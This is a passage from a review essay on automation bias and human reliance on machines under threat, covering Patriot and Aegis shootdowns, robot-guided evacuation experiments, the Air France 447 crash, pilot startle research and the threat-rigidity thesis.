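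Relying less on the system also carried risks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. Fortunately, no more missiles came. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script.

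### Army and Navy doctrine

The Navy's Aegis system has much the same range of modes as Patriot, from manual identification to automatic firing with a veto. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to argue that organisations shape automation bias. In their account, the Army taught crews to trust the machine and made automatic engagement the default in its 2002 manual, while the Navy assigned several sailors to identify each contact and warned them that the equipment might be wrong. Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes case as evidence that a preference for human judgment has risks too.

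The Army half of the argument is fairly convincing, because the British inquiry, the Defense Science Board and Hawley all describe crews trained to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues go slightly further than their source when they say the Board thought the Army preferred automatic mode for its speed. In its published summary, the Board only calls the operating protocol "largely automatic" and says it was designed for heavy missile attacks.

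The evidence about the Navy is much weaker. The quoted training manual dates from 1991, so it cannot show what the Vincennes's crew had learned by 1988. It warns that identification equipment may be faulty, but it also instructs sailors who are short of time and have no correct reply to "assume that the contact is an enemy". Under time pressure, the Patriot crew did something close to this with the Tornado.

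The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of doctrine. Patriot crews in Iraq were mainly defending against ballistic missiles, which leave less time for human judgment than most aircraft do, and they worked in smaller and more isolated units. Kahn and colleagues exclude time constraints, workload and stress from their scope, although these could explain much of the difference. They also compare a handful of disasters without showing how often crews in either service accepted or rejected wrong classifications. A fairer test would give Army and Navy crews the same planted errors and deadlines.

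A more recent shootdown makes the contrast look weaker still. In December 2024, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. Both airmen ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's identification system was not working and the sailors on watch did not know it. Its data link had also been failing, and the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group it was protecting. Navy investigators held the captain responsible because the information available to him, as a whole, did not justify firing. It is unclear whether the system or a sailor first labelled the jet a missile, so this may not have been automation bias. But a crew from the service that supposedly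 favours human judgment made much the same mistake as the Patriot crews, also with faulty identification and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

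## A robot guide in a simulated fire, and whether threat raises trust

Nobody measured how frightened the Vincennes's crew or the Patriot crews were, and nobody can rerun their decisions without the danger. Researchers can stage emergencies, although ethics boards limit how dangerous they can be. The best-known attempt used a smoke machine and a robot guide, and everyone who left the room followed the robot. In several other experiments, people relied on a machine less when a mistake would have worse consequences for them, although some researchers suspect that danger itself makes people trust machines too much.

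### The fire

For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" lead volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. The volunteers expected to read an article there and answer questions about it. They knew the researchers were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, but not that a hidden researcher was controlling it. The main experiment had 26 participants. For half of them, the robot made mistakes on the way, such as entering the wrong room and circling twice.

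While the participant read with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way the participant had come in. Ubergizmo (2016), a technology site, gives a starting number of 30 people. The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons. Of the remaining 28, two stayed in the room and 26 followed the robot.

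The researchers then tested worse robot failures with small groups. In one version, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed during the fire towards a dark room with no visible exit. Most people still did not leave the way they had come in. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

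*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 27 of 29 people whose robot had failed "followed or stood by" it, as did all 13 whose robot had not failed. These totals appear to combine the main experiment with the follow-ups. If so, the follow-ups involved 16 people, and all but two of them followed the robot or stayed with it. Someone who waits beside a robot that is pointing into a dark room has not taken its advice, though waiting could be just as deadly in a real fire.

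The researchers had predicted the opposite. In their model, the risk of following a robot is the loss if it fails multiplied by the probability that it will fail, and a person follows only if that risk is tolerable. A robot that has just got lost should seem likely to fail, and a fire should make the loss large. Most participants said they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake, but they followed it anyway.

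### What the fire could not show

The main experiment measured reliance, but it is doubtful whether it measured over-reliance. The robot pointed to a back exit, and the hallway through which participants had entered was full of smoke, so following the robot was reasonable. Georgia Tech notes that people in real evacuations sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the familiar entrance, a habit a good robot could correct. The dark-room version is a better test, because participants had walked in by another route only minutes earlier, but it had very few participants.

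Every participant experienced the smoke and the alarm, and the lack of a calm control group is a more serious problem for judging whether danger raises trust. The researchers would have needed a second group that the robot offered to lead out after an uneventful session. If nearly everyone in that group had also followed it, the fire would have made no difference to whether people followed the robot.

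That is quite possible, because people often do what a robot asks when nothing is wrong. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction by video. In another experiment, a robot asked passers-by to let it into a locked dormitory. Groups let it in about 70% of the time. People on their own let it in about 80% of the time when it was disguised as a food-delivery robot. Of the 15 people who thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in.

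The robot also belonged to the researchers, who had asked participants at the start to follow it. *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, lists politeness and a belief that following the robot was necessary to complete the experiment among the explanations the researchers considered. Georgia Tech suggests that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. Office workers follow a fire warden in much the same way, without first judging how well the warden knows the route.

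Several participants told the researchers they had assumed the fire was part of the experiment, and others had seen and smelled the smoke without feeling in immediate danger. Participants who found the emergency realistic also followed the robot, so disbelief cannot fully explain why people followed it. If those who doubted the fire followed just as readily, then fear was not necessary for people to follow the robot.

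The high rate of following was probably not due to chance. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm during an unrelated experiment with 112 people, and about 95% of participants followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. They compared people alone with people in groups, and two ways for the robot to guide them, but did not report a comparison with people who heard no alarm.

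### Robots on a screen

Before the fire experiment, the same group had run online experiments in which people were much less forgiving. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people had to find their way out of two simulated mazes and chose before each one whether to use a robot guide. A good robot went straight to the exit, while a poor one wandered before finding it or stopped somewhere else.

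In one experiment, participants could earn a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. In the other, the researchers asked participants to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would survive only if they got out in time.

| | Bonus for speed | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot for the first maze | 84.9% of 106 | 69.8% of 129 |
| Chose it again after good guidance | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
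| Chose it again after poor guidance | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Of those who chose it again after poor guidance, did not say they trusted it | 20 of 42 | 10 of 31 |

People in the simulated emergency were more reluctant to use the robot at the start and more likely to stop using it after a failure. Many explained that they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. Threat may not have caused this lower reliance, because the comparison is between two separate experiments that also differed in other ways. In the emergency experiment, the robot had waving arms and a sign, the instructions called the maze a building, and the clock ran differently. The participants were also in no danger themselves, since only a character on the screen could die.

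Georgia Tech's account of the fire contrasts it with simulations in which people "did not trust a robot that had previously made mistakes". That slightly overstates the difference, because about half of the people in the simulated emergency used the poor robot again, though this was still far fewer than in the fire experiment, where nearly everyone followed the robot. Wagner and colleagues describe a later simulation, much closer to the fire experiment, in which a robot took a roundabout route to a meeting room before an emergency began. Again, far fewer people followed it than followed a robot that had gone straight there.

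*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger might explain the gap, perhaps because frightened people hand over responsibility to the robot. But the building differed from the simulations in other ways besides the smoke. In the mazes, the researchers asked people whether they wanted the robot, which reminded them that they could refuse. In the hallway, many participants did not notice the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot.

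The robot was also physically there. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people who worked with real robots based their trust on the robots' presence and on watching them directly, while people in the virtual version based it on how reliable the robots' alerts were. If that is generally true, a few mistakes would reduce trust in a robot on a screen more than in one standing in the hallway, whether or not there was a fire.

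Virtual reality can make a simulated emergency more vivid without endangering anyone. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, point out that a fake emergency in a real building could hurt people who panic, and that an unconvincing one produces data of doubtful value. They designed a virtual fire and a virtual shooting in which a robot leads people away from clearly marked exits.

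The shooting version, described in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023), addresses some weaknesses of the Georgia Tech experiment. Before the shooting, the robot tells participants that they can go anywhere and leave by any exit, so they should not think the experiment requires them to follow it. It also makes two obvious navigation errors. For a comparison group, the robot announces an emergency and then powers down, which shows what people do without its advice. But the shooting happens in every condition, so the design still cannot separate the effect of danger from ordinary obedience. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants took the crisis seriously and behaved much as people had in physical experiments, but they do not give the share who followed the robot.

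People were also easy to persuade in other simulations. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd if it explained its directions. In simulated life-or-death decisions described in UC Merced's *Study* (2024), about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds when it disagreed with them. Its advice was random, and the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. Many people therefore misplaced their trust in grave decisions, but they might be swayed just as easily in trivial ones.

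### When mistakes cost more

Experimenters have also varied what people stand to lose while keeping the advice the same. In a study by Perkins and colleagues (2010), people planned routes with an automated aid and relied on it less when the scenario described more serious driving hazards.

Hoesterey and Onnasch built a virtual-reality task with a more immediate threat. Participants stood in a capsule beside a tall mast and had to work out which atmospheric condition was present, so that they could protect a ramp before walking across it. If they chose wrongly, the ramp began to crack, and anyone who did not get back in time fell. The capsule stopped either near the ground or high above it. Some people had an aid that recommended an answer, and others had one that only helped them gather and analyse information. People who received recommendations checked less than the others, but the difference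 was much smaller when the capsule was high above the ground.

This is fairly good evidence that a physical threat can make people check more. Its main limitation is that both aids were always right, so nobody had the chance to accept bad advice. The researchers also excluded three people who never checked the aid, despite instructions to check it. They had reason to treat these people as outliers, but complete reliance is also the behaviour the experiment was meant to study.

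Other results are less clear. Lyons and Stokes (2012) gave people advice on a military route from both an automated tool and a human, and people relied more on the tool when the risk of attack was high. However, the human gave no reasons and, in the high-risk condition, always contradicted the record of past attacks, so participants had good grounds for preferring the tool. Sato and colleagues (2020) told some people they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. This threat had no overall effect on trust, though it slightly raised trust in the automation among people with a heavy workload.

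Money also has mixed effects. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews. Everyone earned 50 cents for a correct answer, but participants in one condition also lost 80 cents for a wrong one.

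The threat of losing money made people work harder. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. Whether this helped depended on how the AI explained itself:

- Without an explanation, people became about 6% worse at sticking to a correct answer when the AI was wrong.
- With a written explanation from ChatGPT, they became about 8% worse at this and about 5% worse at accepting good advice.
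- When the system highlighted the words behind its prediction, they became better at accepting good advice and no worse at resisting bad advice.

These differences are small, and in the researchers' statistical models the type of pressure did not significantly predict either kind of reliance. The extra effort may have achieved so little because participants could not easily tell whether the advice was right. People usually identify fake reviews in this collection only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The written explanations did not help them judge, because ChatGPT could produce one for either answer.

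Responsibility can make people less willing to take good advice. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues (2023), in which the pressure of responsibility led to less appropriate use of AI. Like the people who refused to trust a robot with their lives, some managers may feel that a machine should not make a serious decision, even when it would decide better. The managers described what they would do, so the survey doesn't show how they behave when something has gone wrong.

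### Tired operators who checked more

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) had people supervise a simulated industrial process with an aid that helped them find and manage faults, once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. The tired operators were more careful with the aid and less prone to complacency and automation bias, which suggests that an impaired mind is not enough to cause automation bias.

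Reichenbach and colleagues think the operators compensated for their poor condition, which they seem to have recognised, by shifting effort to the main task. As a result, they did worse on their secondary tasks and were at greater risk of doing badly when they had to work without the aid. An operator in a control room might not be able to neglect the other tasks.

This result counts against a simple version of the impairment explanation, in which anything that weakens attention also weakens checking. It does not contradict the fire experiment, because sleep loss is different from fear or time pressure. People who know they are tired can decide to be careful, whereas a frightened person might not notice how fear is affecting them.

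There is little direct evidence about how fear affects reliance on AI advice. Haduong and Smith call the influence of stress on AI-assisted decisions understudied, and their own experiment put money at stake but did not measure fear. A straightforward test would make some participants anxious with the threat of having to give a speech, which Bagheri and Power used to raise people's heart rates. It would then give anxious and calm participants the same advice, containing the same deliberate errors, and compare how much each group checked. Such experiments are scarce, so most claims about panic and AI advice rest on indirect evidence.

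### How the results could fit together

Separating trust from reliance resolves some of the conflict. Nearly half of the people who returned to the poorly performing robot in the bonus experiment did not say that they trusted it. Several thought that a bad guide was better than none, and others were curious. After the fire, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner, Robinette and Howard suspect that participants based this answer on what they had just done. The link between trust and reliance may also depend on the stakes. In an experiment by Chancey and colleagues (2017), people's trust in an automated system explained their compliance with it only when poor performance would prolong the session without extra pay.

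Whether advice is worth checking also depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose a hiking app is wrong about one path in ten, and a two-minute look at a paper map always exposes the mistake. If a wrong path wastes an hour, checking saves six minutes on average, which is more than the two it takes. If a wrong path leads onto thin ice, checking is worth far more. But if rocks have started falling where the hiker is standing, two minutes with a map could be fatal, so it makes sense to follow the app and move.

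Perkins's driving hazards and the breaking ramp resemble the thin ice, because the harm came from acting on a wrong answer. The fire resembles the falling rocks, at least for people who believed in it, because standing in a smoky hallway to compare exits is dangerous in itself. Threat can therefore increase checking when the danger comes from a wrong answer and reduce it when the danger comes from delay, without changing how much people trust the machine. Delay was also deadly in the simulated emergency, but the instructions said that people with a bad guide typically died while about half of those without a guide survived, so dropping a robot that had already failed was the quicker way out.

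A person also needs to have an alternative and notice it. The online participants had a button for choosing the alternative. Many people in the hallway did not see the exit sign, and Wagner, Robinette and Howard concede that people who don't realise they have a choice may not be showing trust. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado also had little alternative to the advice.

The dark room is harder to explain in this way. Participants knew another way out, and the room was blocked by furniture and had no obvious exit, yet most did not turn back. This could be explained by narrowed attention, by the passivity that Wagner, Robinette and Howard say earlier researchers have observed in emergencies, or by the students' assuming that the experimenters wanted them to stay with the robot. With so few participants and no calm group, the experiment cannot show whether people were too frightened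 to think about other exits or were politely waiting for instructions.

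## Air France Flight 447 and taking over when automation fails

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its engines and controls were working. The emergency began when ice disrupted the speed readings and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft by hand. Researchers call it a takeover when a person resumes a task that automation had been doing. People could follow or reject the advice of the robot guide and the Patriot computers, but in a takeover they have to do the work themselves, often after long calm periods with little practice.

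The fullest account is BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French agency that investigates air accidents.

### From cruise to impact

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with three pilots. At about 02:00 Universal Time, the captain left to rest as the aircraft entered a belt of storms near the equator. The co-pilot at the controls had flown 2,936 hours, and the co-pilot who took the captain's seat had flown 6,547. The autopilot was holding the aircraft at 35,000 feet.

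Airliners measure their speed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked Flight 447's probes, and one speed display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control computers switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets its wings, is too steep for the wings to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

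| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The co-pilot flying says "I have the controls" and starts to pull the nose up. |
| 0:05 | The stall warning sounds briefly, then again three seconds later. |
| 0:11 | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display recovers. The aircraft has climbed to about 37,000 feet. |
| 0:46 | The stall warning returns and lasts 54 seconds. The pilot applies full thrust and pulls the nose up again. |
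| 1:37 | The captain comes back. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The pilot's inputs made the aircraft climb at up to 7,000 feet per minute, which slowed it down. The other co-pilot checked the altitude readings, said "according to all three you're climbing", and told him to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. None of the three pilots said that the aircraft was stalling.

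The BEA simulated the first 49 seconds after the disconnection and found that, if the pilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed altitude. The crew would have had to act eventually, because thrust had locked slightly below the level needed for level flight, but the pilot did not need to make any large control movements in the first few seconds. He took over almost at once, and his haste did more harm than a short delay would have done.

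### The flight director and the stall warning

The crew also received automated advice from the flight director, a pair of green bars on each pilot's main display that show which way to steer. If the horizontal bar is above the aircraft's symbol, the pilot should raise the nose, and if it is below, the pilot should lower the nose.

The flight director bars disappeared three seconds after the autopilot disconnected, then came back several times without any action by the crew. At first they were still set for the cruising altitude. When they returned 21 seconds after the disconnection, their target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. The target later changed to 1,400 feet per minute. Four seconds before the long stall warning, the bars reappeared and indicated that the pilot should raise the nose slightly, when he needed to lower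 it.

The BEA thinks the flight director probably influenced the pilot, because he kept the aircraft's symbol close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it. But the BEA also says he may not have been following the bars. The flight recorder did not store the bars' position, so investigators had to calculate it from other data.

The flight director bars can explain only part of what the pilot did. He started the climb before they showed a climb target, and when that target first appeared, they indicated a lower nose position than he was holding. They were also absent for 72 seconds during the fall, and he held the nose up for about 30 of those seconds. The bars may have encouraged the pull that took the aircraft into the stall, but something else must have led him to start the climb and to keep pulling after the stall.

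If he was following the bars, he made a commission error. But the crew also disregarded a correct alert, the stall warning, so a general tendency to trust machines cannot explain what they did. The warning was only a sound, with no specific symbol on the displays. It competed with another alarm, which sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning. The first two stall warnings were also so short that they could have seemed false.

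The pilot flying may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall. Pilots commonly believed this of the A330, and this was reasonable while the computers' normal protections were working. The other co-pilot read out the change of mode, but the pilot flying may not have understood what it meant. If so, he was still relying on a protection that was no longer active, which made a correct stall warning seem false.

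The design of the stall warning made matters worse. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, and it stopped. A pilot who judged his actions by whether the warning stopped would have wrongly learned to pull back, although by then it was probably too late to recover.

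### Crews who kept control

The BEA compared Flight 447 with 13 other cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, and apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. But the BEA found no sign that any crew had used the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed, which tells pilots to set a known nose angle and thrust and to switch off the autopilot and flight director. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed.

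Flight 447's crew were therefore unusual in losing control of the flight path, though not in failing to use the procedure. The BEA could include only flights with enough data and a crew report, so the 13 cases are not a random sample. But they show that pilots can manage without a full diagnosis if they keep the aircraft steady.

The BEA discusses another case separately because it had no crew report. In 2003, the probes on a TAM airliner iced over and both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard. The flight was rough, but the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. An abrupt first reaction was therefore not unique to Flight 447, and a crew could recover from one by acting on the warning.

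In seven of the 13 cases, pilots re-engaged an autopilot before the episode was over. In two of those seven, they re-engaged it when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. The agreement was weak evidence that the readings were correct, as with the Patriot batteries' matching reports. An autopilot acting on false speeds could pitch the aircraft up or down, so in 2010 the European regulator told crews to wait until the speeds had been credible for 30 seconds before reconnecting it.

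### Startle and surprise

The BEA attributes the pilot's first excessive movements largely to startle, made worse by his lack of practice at high altitude. Startle is different from surprise, though pilots often use the words interchangeably. Startle is a reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus. A person blinks and tenses within about a tenth of a second, and a stress response follows if the threat persists. Surprise is a reaction to a mismatch between what a person expected and what happens. A thunderclap can startle a pilot who knew a storm was coming, while a gauge that moves slowly towards an impossible value can surprise a pilot without startling them. According to Inside Science, a sudden autopilot disconnection can both startle and surprise.

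Pilots' reports blur the distinction between startle and surprise. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* cites a search of a US incident database that found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle between 1994 and 2013. Only 37% of the startle incidents involved an intense stimulus such as a loud noise. Many of the other pilots who reported startle may only have been surprised.

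In 2017, Annemarie Landman and colleagues in the Netherlands proposed a model of how startle and surprise affect pilots. In their model, people interpret events through a "frame", an understanding of what is going on that guides what they look for and do. Pilots are surprised when events don't fit their frame, and they then have to build a new one. This "reframing" takes time and deliberate thought. Startle interrupts what the pilot is doing and directs attention to the threat, and the stress that follows leaves less capacity for reframing.

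Landman, Groen and colleagues write in *Keep Calm and Reframe* that even a minor surprise can lead pilots to respond by reflex instead of analysing the situation. Stress can also narrow people's attention to evidence that supports their existing understanding of what is happening. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* describes pilots who try to confirm a mistaken understanding when they should be looking for new information.

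The pilot of Flight 447 may have used a mistaken frame of this kind. He said "I have the impression we have speed", cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, which suggests he thought the aircraft was flying too fast. Several cues seemed to support this, as the air was noisy, the aircraft was shaking, and a message on the display gave a maximum speed but no minimum. On the A330, that kind of shaking occurs only near a stall, but pilots' training material also associated it with excessive speed. The Vincennes's crew may have similarly interpreted their data to fit a mistaken belief.

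However, poor training could have led a calm pilot to make the same error, since someone who has learned that shaking can mean excessive speed could misinterpret it without being stressed. The BEA had voice recordings and control movements but no measure of fear, so it could judge whether the pilots were startled only from their behavior.

In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tested the two reactions in a moving simulator. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short flights, six of which included an event such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a blank display. While flying, they heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. After each flight, they rated how startled and how surprised they had been on scales from 1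 to 5.

Each extra point on the startle rating was associated with answers 49 milliseconds slower. Surprise had no significant effect once the researchers allowed for startle and for differences between pilots and events. Neither rating was significantly related to accuracy.

Startle had a small effect, and an increase across the full range from 1 to 5 would slow answers by only about 200 milliseconds. The type of event mattered more. An engine failure slowed answers by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off. Answers slowed only briefly after the lightning strike and the blank display, but they stayed slow for all 28 seconds measured when pilots had to struggle to control the aircraft. This suggests that the work of controlling an aircraft can disrupt thinking for longer than the initial startle does.

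The study also cannot show that startle caused the slower answers, because pilots who had struggled may have rated themselves as more startled afterwards. The lack of an effect of surprise does not refute Landman's model either. Clicking for odd and even numbers tests spare attention, not whether a pilot has understood a failure, and Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much reframing. On Flight 447, by contrast, three pilots could not explain the failure in more than four minutes.

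### Reliance without practice

In the multitasking experiments, people missed automation failures that came without an alert. Flight 447's autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, and the crew noticed at once, but they lacked a clear idea of what had happened and practice in what to do next.

The co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, and normal flights gave them no practice because the autopilot did it. They had learned about stalls in simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet. In those sessions, they knew the warning was coming and had prepared their response. The margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller at cruising altitude, so control movements that would be harmless lower down can cause a stall.

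The pilots had also practised losing their speed readings a few months earlier, but the exercise followed a known script and produced none of the fault messages that filled their screen over the Atlantic. It therefore did not teach them to recognise the emergency in this form. The BEA recommended adding surprise to simulator training.

Better displays might have reduced the need for practice. The flight-control computers had detected a problem consistent with blocked probes, but the messages listed only its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust control. The more experienced co-pilot lost seconds reading them out. He then switched the other pilot's display to a different speed sensor just as the original one was about to recover, which left that pilot without a valid speed for longer. A plain message that the speeds were unreliable could have pointed both men to the right procedure.

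Someone who accepts wrong advice may be able to do the task alone and may need only to check, but someone who takes over from a machine needs skill and an up-to-date understanding of the situation, and cannot acquire either on the spot. Relying on the machine can therefore cause harm later by reducing practice. Suppose an autopilot fails on one flight in 10,000 and otherwise flies more smoothly than a person. Using it makes sense on every flight, but a pilot who always does so may have thousands of hours in the cockpit and almost no relevant practice when it fails. A pilot who considers only the current flight will miss this problem, because the lack of practice builds up over many flights.

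This does not mean that airlines should use less automation overall. The crews in the 13 other cases flew the same types of aircraft and kept control, so dependence on the autopilot alone cannot explain the crash. There is a stronger case that the training gap contributed, because the BEA identified specific skills that the co-pilots had not practised.

Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that a lower French court cleared Airbus and Air France in 2023, and that an appeal court reversed the decision on 21 May 2026. The appeal court called them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal, Newsday (2026) reported. The verdict concerns criminal liability,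 which the BEA's investigation was not meant to settle. It does not conflict with the finding that the pilot's movements started the climb, because a company can be responsible for putting people in a position where such a mistake is likely.

### Drivers and people who supervise software

Takeovers are commonly measured by how long they take, but Flight 447 shows why speed alone is a poor guide to safety. The crew did very well by that measure, because the pilot took the controls within seconds. The same problem arises when a car returns control to its driver. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane would score better than one who takes over after five seconds, checks the mirrors and brakes gently, even though the slower takeover is safer. A useful test would also measure how well people steer and how long they need to understand the traffic around them.

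A driver has some advantages over an airline pilot at night, because the road is usually visible and the driver can often stop. But a driver may have much less training and only a few seconds before a collision, whereas Flight 447's crew had most of a minute before the stall. Car makers therefore cannot use findings about pilots' reaction times to decide how much warning to give.

An engineer whose AI coding agent stops halfway through a database update has probably not been startled by a loud noise and is not in physical danger. Unlike a pilot, the engineer can often pause the work, read a log and restore an earlier version, so the best first response may be to stop everything. The reflexes that may have affected the pilot's hands matter little here.

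The need to reframe probably carries over better. If the agent made 300 changes that the engineer only skimmed, the engineer must work out what it was trying to do and which changes took effect before it is safe to continue. Error messages that list consequences without naming the cause would slow this down, as they did in the cockpit. An engineer who has let the agent handle every update for a year may also have forgotten how to do one by hand.

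The comparison is closer when the system can't be paused. An engineer can leave a half-finished update to a test database until morning. If the same agent were running a hospital's live medication system, doctors would need correct records while the engineer was still trying to understand the failure, and stopping the system could endanger patients.

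## How groups and organisations decide under threat

The pilots of Flight 447 could consult only each other, but large emergencies usually involve a chain of command, with some people gathering information and others deciding. Danger can then change who hears what and who decides, as well as what each person notices. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton drew on earlier research on individuals, groups and organisations to develop the best-known account of these changes, the threat-rigidity thesis, in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981).

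### The threat-rigidity thesis

*Changes in the work environment for creativity* (Amabile and Conti, 1999) summarises how the theory of Staw and colleagues defines a threat, as an external event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests. Staw and colleagues argued that under threat, people attend to fewer sources of information, and decisions pass to fewer people, higher up the hierarchy. Both effects push the group towards its dominant response, which is whatever it has learned best.

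*Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?* (Kamphuis, 2010) illustrates the whole sequence with an ambush in Iraq. A company's commanders mistook a large ambush for a small hit-and-run attack. They interpreted conflicting information to fit that belief, ordered a reaction force to drive straight into the ambush, and turned down valuable help from their battalion because they wanted to stay in control.

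Staw and colleagues thought rigidity could help when a threat resembles earlier ones, because a response that worked before may be right again. A hospital facing its usual winter rush of flu patients does well to use last year's plan, because the staff know it and don't have to debate it. But if the disease is new and spreads before patients have symptoms, the same plan could fill the wards with infected people. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) complain that later writers have mostly forgotten this distinction and treat rigidity as a fault.

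The thesis also has a second half that is cited less often. Staw and colleagues predicted that a group unites behind its leader when it blames the threat on something outside and thinks it can win. When it blames its own failings or expects to lose, they predicted more dissent, weaker leadership and looser control. This is plausible, but it makes the thesis hard to refute. Researchers can count either centralisation or looser control as support unless they established beforehand what the group blamed and whether it expected to succeed.

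The original evidence was fairly weak too. Much of the research on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s, and the studies that Staw and colleagues combined did not all use the same definitions of "threat" and "control". More than 40 years later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found that researchers often use the theory without keeping to its assumptions and still need to clarify which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.

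### Experiments on threatened groups

Gladstein and Reilly tested the thesis in 1985 with a business simulation called Tycoon. Kamphuis cites their experiment as evidence that threatened groups restrict information, and one by Argote, Turner and Fichman (1989) as evidence that such groups tighten control. But in *Shocking the Crowd*, Zhang, Livneh and colleagues (2017) list the 1989 experiment among those that found no centralisation under threat. They also judge that the thesis fits organisations better than it fits groups in experiments.

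Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested centralisation in pairs. They told 78 students at a US Navy technical school that each would work with a partner, whom the students saw only on videotape. For some, the partner was a lieutenant, who outranked them, and for others a seaman, whom they outranked. Students judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw the partner's choice, and then made a final choice. The experimenters arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time.

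Students in half of the conditions were put under stress. They expected a small amount of tear gas to enter the room during the task, and learned that only their own final answers would count towards the team's score. No gas was released. The table shows how often students gave up their own answer after a disagreement.

| Partner | No stress | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant (higher rank) | 43.0% | 58.9% |
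| Seaman (lower rank) | 26.7% | 40.5% |

Under stress, students deferred more to their partner, and by similar amounts whether they were paired with a lieutenant or a seaman. If stress concentrated authority at the top, they would have deferred more to a lieutenant but less to a seaman. Driskell and Salas suggest that stress makes people keener to compare their judgment with someone else's, or to share the responsibility.

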